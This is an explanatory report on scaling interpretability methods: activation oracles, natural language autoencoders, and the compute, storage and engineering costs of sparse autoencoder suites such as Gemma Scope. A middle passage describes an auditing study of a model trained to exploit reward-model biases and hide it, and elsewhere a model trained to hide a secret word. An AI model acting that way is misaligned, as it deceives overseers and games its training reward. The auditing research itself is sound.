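Researchers can also train a language model to read activations, so that they don't need a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, compares several versions of this approach. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced, researchers train the model on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they tell the subject model to bring up quantum mechanics, take an activation from the conversation, and train a second model to answer questions from it about what the assistant will do.

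Karvonen and others call such question-answering models activation oracles. They found that training the oracles first on a simpler task improves them. One such task is reproducing up to 50 of the tokens that came before the activation. The answers come from ordinary text, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoders add a sparse layer of learned concepts between the activation and the answer. The answer then has to depend on a few concepts that researchers can inspect, although the model could still infer the wrong answer from them.

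More training data did not reliably improve the oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained versions for Claude Opus 4.6 on 16,000 to 3 million passages before teaching them to answer questions. On a test about hints in a prompt, the versions trained on 2 million and 3 million passages ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. The question-answering data came from a single narrow dataset, so a broader one might have prevented this. These experiments did not test Huang and colleagues' design.

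An oracle can also produce a plausible answer from the wording of the question. For example, if it is asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it can answer "yes" without getting that information from the activation. Simple rewording changed scores by up to 10%. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

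### Describing activations in ordinary language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions. It uses two copies of the subject model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Both train to reduce the squared error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is text. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower error more likely. If two descriptions give errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training favours the first.

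Training was unstable when it started from plain copies, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step alone, the copies explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. After further training, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80%.

The share of variance explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If a tenfold increase in steps raised it from 60% to 70%, reaching 80% would take another tenfold increase. The gains from more compute are therefore predictable but far from proportional. For Gemma 3 27B, training raised the share from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours.

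Better reconstruction doesn't always mean better explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them during training. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to hide, but got worse at revealing the historical period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. Two other scores barely changed. The paper suggests that an NLA may drop information useful to an auditor if it contributes little to reconstruction.

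*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related objection that the training score compares vectors and doesn't check the claims in a description. A description could help the reconstructor find the right vector even if some of its statements were false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the company can't check a description's accuracy directly and uses reconstruction instead.

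Many of the statements are false. For example, an NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to fix the problem. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the rate substantially with 50 extra steps in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Both groups could check only claims about the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's thinking.

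Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture more than the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the "rabbit" couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's description at the end of the first line again pointed to the planned rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

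Describing activations in long texts takes a lot of compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. By contrast, a laboratory needs to explain a latent only once. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations over a window of tokens before describing them. Averaging helped reveal when a model was making up facts, which affects many neighbouring tokens, but made it harder to find the secret word, which showed up mainly in one place.

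Someone with compute to spend could also give the transcript to a stronger model. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language or a book's period more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs are therefore more promising for revealing information that a model has but leaves out of its output.

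### When the analyst's work becomes compute

The methods above turn activations into text, which AI agents can search, summarise and use to plan further experiments. If agents can do an analyst's work, a laboratory that wants more analysis can buy more inference instead of hiring more people. Interpretability would then be limited by compute rather than labour, even if wider dictionaries add very little.

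How much automation can increase output depends on how much of the work agents can't do. Suppose an investigation takes 100 hours of human work, and agents can take over 80 of them. Even with unlimited compute, people must still do the other 20, so the same staff can complete at most five times as many investigations. If people are needed for only one hour, the limit is 100 times as many. More compute produces more investigations until a laboratory reaches that limit, after which labour is the constraint again.

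The best evidence on such agents comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who automated the search for a model's hidden goal. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It learned of these biases from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the target, examined its activations, and wrote a report on the cause of its behaviour.

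Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the target's training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. An SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA had an advantage here because it started as a copy of the target and so had the target's knowledge of the invented study.

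The agents had clear weaknesses. The NLA helped them explain the habits they had found, but did not significantly increase the number they found. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents limited to the pretraining data, because the first group searched mainly the later stages of training and the revealing documents were in the pretraining data. People also did important parts of the work. They chose the layer for the NLA, and the explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. They set the question, knew there was something to find, and adjusted the grading rules until the automated grader agreed with their judgements on 22 reports.

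The experiment varied the agents' tools, not their token budgets. It shows that a better tool made automated analysis more successful, but not how much more the agents would have discovered with ten times as much inference. The relationship between inference and discoveries is central to the argument that interpretability will become compute-bound. If agents repeat the same mistakes, such as searching the wrong data, running more of them will add little.

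People might also still have to check the hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the responses, and they confirmed this by finding such examples. If agents produced 1,000 hypotheses like this and each took a person an hour to check, the checking would take about six months of full-time work.

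## What training costs in computation, storage and engineering

Training a dictionary takes processor time, memory, disk space, a fast connection between disks and processors, and engineers to make these work together. Processor time and memory are the first limits on training one very wide dictionary. When a laboratory trains hundreds of dictionaries to cover every layer of a model, storing and moving the activations may be harder than doing the arithmetic.

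### The cost of one dictionary

A dense SAE, meaning one that computes every latent on every token, takes about

12 × n × d × T

arithmetic operations to train, where n is the width, d is the length of the activation vector and T is the number of training tokens. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each example. The encoder and the decoder have n × d parameters each, which gives 6 × 2nd × T.

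Counting the operations also gives the 12. A training step consists mainly of six computations: running the encoder, running the decoder, and finding the gradients for the encoder's weights, the decoder's weights, the latents' activations and the offset b_pre. Each does one multiplication and one addition for every entry in an n × d matrix, for a total of 12 operations per entry.

Gemma Scope includes dictionaries with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, each trained on 8 billion tokens. The model's activation vectors have 3,584 numbers, so the formula gives 12 × 131,072 × 3,584 × 8 billion, or about 4.5 × 10^19 operations per dictionary.

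Published timings support this estimate. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of this width in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. The formula gives 23 trillion operations for the batch, or about 510 trillion per second. Each chip is rated at a maximum of about 123 trillion per second, so the eight chips ran at 52% of their combined maximum, close to the 50.8% the team reports. At this speed, the whole run takes about a day.

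The table applies the formula to three widths in Gemma Scope. The times assume one H100, an Nvidia processor, sustaining 400 trillion operations per second. The memory column allows 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps.

| Latents | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 2.8 × 10^18 | 2 hours | 2 GB |
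| 131,072 | 8 billion | 4.5 × 10^19 | 31 hours | 15 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 7.2 × 10^20 | 500 hours | 120 GB |

The widest dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but takes 256 times as much computation, because it trains on four times as many tokens. At this precision, it no longer fits in the 80 GB of memory on a standard H100. Training is still inexpensive for a large laboratory. At an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour, 500 hours cost $1,250, less than most laboratories pay an engineer for a week.

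Producing the activations takes additional computation. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, more than three times as many as training the 131,072-latent dictionary. But one run produces activations at every layer, so a project that trains dictionaries for all the layers can use the same run for all of them.

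### Gemma Scope

Early SAEs needed little computation, storage or engineering. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activation vectors in under an hour on a single A40 GPU. Less than a year later, Gemma Scope trained hundreds of SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each.

Lieberum and colleagues wanted to let outside researchers trace computations through a whole model, which requires dictionaries at every layer. They trained SAEs at three sites per layer: the attention head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. They covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Most SAEs come in several levels of sparsity, and counting each level separately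 gives over 2,000 SAEs.

The project used over 20% as much compute as the training of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, so 20% is about 6.3 × 10^22, or roughly 1,400 times the compute needed to train one 131,072-latent dictionary for the 9B model. The 9B model has 42 layers with three sites each, or 126 sites in total. If each site had dictionaries of this width at five levels of sparsity, they would account for a little under half of the project's compute. Most of the compute therefore went into covering many sites at several sparsity levels, rather than into training extremely wide dictionaries.

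On H100s, 6.3 × 10^22 operations would take about 44,000 processor-hours and cost about $110,000 at the assumed price, not including data storage. This is probably less than it costs to employ one of the researchers for a year.

Lieberum and colleagues saved every number in an activation vector at 32-bit precision, which takes 4 bytes. For one site in the 9B model, the total is

8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

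or about 104 tebibytes (TiB), which the team rounds to 100. The 126 sites of the 9B model take about 12 pebibytes (PiB), where a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes. The 2B model has shorter vectors and fewer layers, and its 78 sites bring the total to about 17 PiB. Longer runs for the widest dictionaries, activations from the 27B model and some spare data raised it to about 20 PiB.

### Storing activations or regenerating them

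A laboratory can avoid storing activations by running the subject model during SAE training and discarding each activation after use. Google DeepMind decided against this because it had calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days would give a tenfold saving. Regenerating one token's activation requires running the token through up to 9 billion parameters, which takes about 18 billion operations for the full model. Storing the activation for one site takes 14 kilobytes on a hard drive.

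The saving from storing activations depends on how often researchers reuse them. Suppose producing the activations costs R and storing them costs R/10. If the researchers train one dictionary, storage raises the cost from R to 1.1R. If they train ten dictionaries at different times, regenerating the activations for each costs 10R in total, while producing and storing them once costs 1.1R. Lieberum and colleagues needed SAEs of several widths and sparsity levels at the same site, and they valued being able to retrain an SAE whenever they wanted to test a change.

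Generating activations during training is better when disk space is limited or disks are too slow. It is also better when researchers already know which settings they want, because they can train all the dictionaries at the same time from one run of the subject model.

The team expected storing activations to be cheaper in general than regenerating them, but this depends on prices. If storage rents for $20 per terabyte per month, keeping one site's 115 terabytes for ten days costs about $770. Regenerating the activations takes about 100 hours on an H100, which costs only about $260 at the price assumed above. Storage for all of Gemma Scope would cost about $450,000 per month, exceeding the $110,000 cost of computation in about a week. A company that owns many hard drives may pay far less for storage, so Google's conclusion may not apply to an academic group that rents both disks and processors.

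### Moving the data

Stored activations also have to reach the processors quickly enough. In the 45-millisecond step, the eight chips use 4,096 vectors of 14,336 bytes each, or about 59 megabytes. This requires a disk read speed of about 1.2 gibibytes (GiB) per second, consistent with the team's statement that one SAE needs more than 1 GiB per second. Language models rarely have this problem because they train on tokens, which take only about 4 bytes each to store. An SAE reads thousands of times as much data per token and does much less arithmetic with it.

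Narrower dictionaries need data even faster. With 16,384 latents, each step takes an eighth of the arithmetic, so the same chips could process data eight times as fast, at almost 10 GiB per second. Training five such dictionaries at once from separate copies of the data would require nearly 50 GiB per second. If storage could not supply data as fast as the processors used it, adding processors would not speed up training.

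Lieberum and colleagues solved this with shared servers. For each site, several servers read different parts of the stored data and keep recent batches in memory. All the training jobs for that site request batches from these servers, so one disk read can supply many SAEs. Jobs run at different speeds, and some crash, so each keeps a record of the batches it has used. If a job falls behind, the servers can go through the data again to supply what it missed. SAEs may therefore be trained on somewhat different data in a different order, which the team accepted in return for higher speed.

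The activations also need shuffling. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to be about the same subject, and a dictionary trained on them in order could learn patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling became harder with scale, according to Anthropic's 2024 account of its engineering problems. At first, the team's whole training set fitted on one GPU and was trivial to shuffle. When the data outgrew the available memory, the team could have built a distributed shuffle that worked on petabytes, but chose another approach.

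Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their data in groups of about a million activations. For Gemma 2 9B, each group takes about 13 GiB, which fits in one machine's memory. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but they did not test this systematically. If they are wrong, many published dictionaries may have a small defect that more training compute would not fix.

### Splitting a dictionary between processors

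Engineers can divide SAE training between chips in two ways. In data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the dictionary and processes part of the batch, and the chips must combine their gradients for every parameter at each step. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds some of the latents and processes the whole batch, and the chips only have to add up their contributions to the reconstruction.

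For the 131,072-latent dictionary, a full set of gradients takes about 3.8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while the reconstructions for a batch take 59 megabytes. Tensor parallelism exchanges the reconstructions instead of the gradients, so it sends about 64 times less data between chips. But every chip then needs the whole batch, so loading the data takes longer. Google DeepMind used data parallelism for its narrowest dictionaries, where loading was the bottleneck, and tensor parallelism for all the others.

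### Gemma Scope 2 and models that span layers

For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as the first Gemma Scope used, and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Every dictionary in the new collection also has a version for the chat-tuned model.

The number of parameters in dictionaries that span several layers grows faster than the number of layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every MLP output it helps to predict, from its own layer to the last. With L layers, the decoders connect L(L + 1)/2 pairs of layers, so doubling L roughly quadruples the number of decoder parameters.

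Suppose every layer has 10,000 latents. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and activation vectors of 1,152 numbers. Separate transcoders for each layer would have about 300 million decoder parameters in total, while a cross-layer transcoder would have about 4 billion. For Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, the totals would be about 3.3 billion and 105 billion. That cross-layer transcoder would have almost four times as many parameters as the model itself. This is probably why McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. They trained the four-layer crosscoders for every size of Gemma 3 in the collection.

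They used three methods to keep the cost down:

- **Sparse kernels.** A kernel is a low-level routine that runs on the processor. Most latents are inactive on any given token, so a sparse kernel reads only the decoder directions of the active ones instead of multiplying a whole matrix by zeros. If 100 latents are active and each writes to at most L layers, the decoder handles at most 100 × L directions. The effective computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.
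- **Sharding.** Sparse kernels reduce the arithmetic but not the number of parameters to store. The team split the decoder weights across many devices and avoided splitting the batch where possible, so that the devices did not have to exchange full sets of gradients.
- **Starting from single-layer dictionaries.** Single-layer models train faster and are easier to run in parallel, so the team used their latents to initialise the multi-layer ones.

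Joining the single-layer dictionaries together gave many latents for the same concept at different layers. McDougall and colleagues therefore chose latents layer by layer, from first to last, and after each choice excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity by comparing the early latent's decoder direction with the later latents' encoder directions. The combined dictionary started with many active latents, and training lowered the target number to its final value over 50,000 steps. In a crosscoder, the directions were still fairly similar to their starting values after training, which suggests that the single-layer latents were a good starting point. The team says this reduced training time but does not give a figure.

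### A hypothetical frontier-size model

The largest AI companies do not publish the dimensions of their models, so this estimate uses invented ones. Suppose a model has 100 layers, activation vectors of 16,384 numbers and 100 billion parameters active on each token. A laboratory wants to train a dictionary of about a million latents, at one level of sparsity, for each of three sites per layer. Each dictionary trains on 16 billion tokens, as the widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope did.

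| Quantity | One site | All 300 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Stored activations at 32-bit precision | 1.05 petabytes | 315 petabytes |
| Operations to train the dictionaries | 3.3 × 10^21 | 9.9 × 10^23 |
| Operations to run the subject model once | 3.2 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^21 |

Training all the dictionaries would take about three times as much compute as training GPT-3. On H100s, that is about 690,000 processor-hours, or about $1.7 million at the assumed price. Storing all the activations at once would take nearly three times the storage *Gemma Scope 2* used.

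The laboratory could reduce the storage by working on 30 sites at a time and deleting the activations before moving on. It would then need only 32 petabytes at once, or 16 at 16-bit precision. It would have to run the subject model ten times instead of once, but this would add only about 3% to the total computation, because running the model takes little computation compared with training wide dictionaries. A laboratory with the engineers to do this can therefore get around the storage limit with a modest amount of extra compute.

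Running a frontier-size model also requires special software. Goodfire describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers adapted an inference server, the software companies use to run models for customers, because it was already highly optimised. At the same rate, 16 billion activations would take five or six nights. This suggests that a company much smaller than Google or Anthropic can collect enough activations from a very large open model to train at least a few dictionaries.

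### Reducing the work of the encoder

Sparse kernels speed up five of the six main computations in training, but not the encoder's forward pass, because the SAE has to compute every latent's value to find the largest ones. If the other five took no compute, the total would fall sixfold, from 12ndT to 2ndT. With sparse kernels, the encoder takes most of the time, and storing its values takes most of the memory. For a million latents and a batch of 4,096 tokens, those values take 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

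Mudide and colleagues reduce this computation with a Switch SAE, a design adapted from mixture-of-experts language models. They divide the latents among N smaller SAEs, called experts. A small network called a router gives each expert a probability based on the activation vector, and only the most probable expert processes the vector. The Switch SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability so that training can improve the router too. An extra loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts.

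Each token passes through only n/N latents, so training computation falls from 12ndT to about 12ndT/N. With about a million latents and 64 experts, each token takes about as much computation as in a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

In experiments on GPT-2 small with about 820 million training tokens, Switch SAEs could often reach the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. With the same number of latents, though, they did slightly worse than TopK SAEs. Switch SAEs with up to 128 experts still mostly did better than SAEs with the original ReLU design, while using up to 128 times fewer operations per token.

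The main disadvantage of Switch SAEs is that they duplicate latents. If two experts receive text about chemistry, each may need its own latents for the same chemical concepts. Between 5% and 10% of latents had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs. The loss of quality depended on the site. The table compares TopK and Switch SAEs of the same width with 64 active latents, where the Switch SAEs have eight experts. "Predictions preserved" measures the model's performance when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale from 0% (the activation is replaced with zeros) to 100% (the activation is unchanged).

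| Site | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Predictions preserved, TopK | Predictions preserved, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 96.1% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 84.6% | 80.3% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 78.2% | 73.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

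On this evidence, a Switch SAE is a good choice for a wide dictionary on the residual stream, but not for a suite that covers every site. The tenfold saving is in operations, not hours. Mudide and colleagues expect training to take less time on large clusters, where each expert could have its own GPU. However, they tested only small models and did not measure whether duplication makes the latents less useful.

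### Sharing dictionaries between layers and models

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) therefore train one dictionary for each group of neighbouring layers. If collecting the activations takes A units of computation and training one dictionary takes D, then training a separate dictionary for each of L layers takes A + LD in total, while training one for each of G groups takes A + GD.

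To choose which layers share a dictionary, the researchers measure the angle between the activations at each pair of layers and repeatedly merge the most similar groups. For each possible number of groups, they average the largest angular distance within each group. They choose the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2, because reconstruction worsened faster above that value. During training, each activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group, so a shared dictionary trains on no more data than a dictionary for a single layer.

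On three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, this method used 42.5%, 53.3% and 53.7% fewer operations. Unexplained variance rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Automated interpretation scores barely changed, although the test used only 64 latents per SAE. The method also leaves fewer latents to explain.

Training a separate but narrower dictionary for each layer can save the same amount of compute. On Pythia-1B, the narrower dictionaries left 18.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 18.2% for the grouped dictionaries. Replacing activations with the narrower dictionaries' reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 8.1%, compared with 6.4% for the grouped ones. Sharing therefore made modestly better use of the compute. Ghilardi and colleagues did not test other model families, where the savings may differ.

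Another option is to keep one dictionary per layer but start training each from a neighbouring layer's trained dictionary. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) found in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* that dictionaries transfer to both later and earlier layers, but that reconstruction is worse at more distant ones. The method therefore works best when a laboratory moves through the model one layer at a time. This makes it harder to train all the dictionaries in parallel, so calendar time could increase even as compute falls.

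Dictionaries can also transfer from a base model to its chat-tuned version, which avoids training a second dictionary. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B increased that model's prediction loss by 0.863 when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the model's activations. On the chat version, the increase was 0.886, less than 3% more. But the test used ordinary web text, where the two models are likely to behave similarly. Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent found that finetuning on real chats improved its SAEs, so a dictionary that transfers well on web text may still miss what matters in conversations. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues finetuned each base-model dictionary on user prompts and the chat model's replies, rather than reusing it unchanged or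 training a new one from scratch.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues extend the idea to models of different sizes. They learn an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) from one model's residual stream to another's, and use it to convert the weights of an SAE. They found that small and large models represent concepts in very similar ways, so a laboratory could train an SAE on a small model and transfer it to a larger one. This would save the most training on concepts that both models have, because the transferred SAE would need further training to learn any that only the larger model has.

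### What smaller budgets can produce

Several recent suites used far fewer resources than Google's. *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers language models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and has 36 dictionaries for each subject model. Each dictionary was trained on 150 million tokens with one to six GPUs, and the file sizes imply about 16,000 latents per dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per dictionary, but only on the residual stream.

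He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs to train dictionaries for three chat-tuned Qwen3 models on 5 to 9 billion tokens each. The "millions" in the title is the total number of latents across hundreds of dictionaries, each with at most about 65,000. By the formula, the whole suite took around 2 × 10^21 operations, about a thirtieth as many as Gemma Scope. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 14 such GPUs would take about a month to do this.

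The team covered all three sites at every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream at the first nine of the 8B model's 36 layers. They say they will train the rest later, and describe training and evaluating large collections as expensive. Compute limits how much of a model a group with 14 GPUs can cover, though the same work would be a minor expense for a frontier laboratory.

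Such a group might also need much less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on activations from Qwen3-8B, each with about 64,000 latents and similar sparsity. One trained on a random 5 million tokens preserved 98.4% of the model's predictions, compared with 98.9% for one trained on 500 million. The dictionary trained on less data had a slightly lower automated interpretation score (0.852, compared with 0.866) but did better on several other tests, including those for feature absorption and for detecting concepts with a single latent. Storing the activations for 5 million tokens takes about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, while 500 million tokens take about 8 terabytes.

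However, the paper's other main conclusion is that similar scores do not guarantee that another training run would find the same latents. The result is also unlikely to hold at much greater widths. With 86 latents active per token, each of 64,000 latents would activate about 6,600 times on average during training on 5 million tokens. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, the average would be about 13, and latents for rare concepts would probably never activate.

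## How many features are missing, and what finding them would cost

A model trained on trillions of tokens can answer questions about many things that its training text seldom mentions. Dictionaries have latents for only some of these things. The main evidence on which ones they include comes from Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. That evidence gives a rough idea of how much wider a dictionary must be to include rarer concepts, and how much compute that would take.

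### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues checked whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept in three steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five latents with the highest activations and had Sonnet write an explanation of each one.
3. A person read the five explanations and judged whether any of them named the concept as the most important thing the latent responds to.

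The standard was fairly strict. An explanation that referred to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but "especially" Feynman would just pass.

Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found, and that larger dictionaries might recover some of the missing ones.

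The 60% figure could be too low, because the test misses a latent that ranks below the top five or has a vague explanation. The conclusion also depends on Sonnet having a separate direction in the middle layer for each borough it can name. Sonnet could instead store the name elsewhere, or represent the borough as a combination of broader features.

### How often a concept has to occur

Coverage improved as the dictionaries grew. Templeton and colleagues then studied what determined which concepts got a latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings. They estimated how often each name occurred by searching a sample of text similar to the SAEs' training data.

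Frequency explained most of the pattern. Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or not at all lacked one. A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a similar frequency in all four categories. In each dictionary, that frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents.

| Latents | Dead at the end of training | Live latents | A concept has an even chance of a latent if it occurs about once in |
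|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The widest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but it reached concepts only about 11 times as rare, because most of its latents had died. If only 7% had died, as in OpenAI's largest dictionary, the rule predicts that the widest dictionary would have reached concepts occurring about once in 31 million tokens.

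The cutoff is gradual, so some concepts below it have latents and some above it do not. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries almost coincided.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common word in ordinary text has a frequency of about c/n, where c is a constant. If concepts follow the same law and a dictionary's N live latents represent the N most common ones, the rarest of these has a frequency of about c/N. Doubling the number of live latents would then halve the frequency a concept needs to have a latent.

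Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide some theoretical support in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole list approximately recovers the features most prevalent in its training data. The conditions include that the number of active latents suits the data and that no two features always occur together.

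The theory predicts that dictionaries trained on different text should share the features that occur often in both. Across pairs of dictionaries trained on five kinds of text, between 26% and 59% of features matched. Principal component analysis, a standard alternative, mostly gave no matches and never more than 15%. These dictionaries had at most 131,072 latents and came from models that turn whole texts into vectors, so the tests don't show whether the rule holds at the widths Anthropic used.

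The rule comes from concepts with one-word names, and nobody can count instances of sarcasm or evasiveness by searching for a word. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the result does not show whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data or in Sonnet's matters. A laboratory can add examples of a rare concept to the SAE's data, but that will not help if Sonnet itself saw too few to form a clear feature.

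### A billion live latents

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, about 83 times the 12 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Compute grows with the product of latents and training tokens, so the increase in compute depends on how many more tokens the wider dictionary needs.

Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must be trained on a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. OpenAI's measurements of how many tokens SAEs need to converge imply slower growth.

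| Assumption about training tokens | Increase in tokens | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the number of latents | 83 times | about 7,000 times |
| OpenAI's trend for GPT-4 (n^0.65) | 18 times | about 1,500 times |
| OpenAI's trend for GPT-2 small (n^0.6) | 14 times | about 1,200 times |

Neither assumption is reliable when extrapolated this far. Gao and colleagues expect their trend to break at some point, and under the GPT-4 version of that trend, a dictionary 83 times wider would give each latent only about a fifth as many chances to learn. The trend also describes when average error stops falling, and rare concepts have little effect on that average.

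Proportional growth depends on every feature needing the same number of examples. Rare features might need more, since common ones interfere with them, or fewer, if training can build on related latents. The frequency rule comes from three dictionaries, the largest of which has 11 times as many live latents as the smallest, and the extrapolation extends to 83 times the largest of those counts. Even if the share of dead latents stayed at 65%, a billion live latents would require almost 3 billion in total.

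If data does grow in proportion to the number of live latents, compute grows as the square of that number. Doubling the compute would then add about 41% more concepts, and reaching concepts ten times rarer would take 100 times as much compute. Under Zipf's law, each tenfold increase in width also adds roughly the same share of all concept mentions, so each equal gain in how much of an ordinary text the latents cover would take 100 times as much compute as the last.

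### Anthropic's estimate for a full set

Even a billion latents might be far too few to capture all of a model's features. In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, notes that the largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude can also provide information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary captured, and probably more.

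Olah compares these features to dark matter. They might be the vast majority of all features, though each is less important because it is uncommon. He thinks features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough in efficiency.

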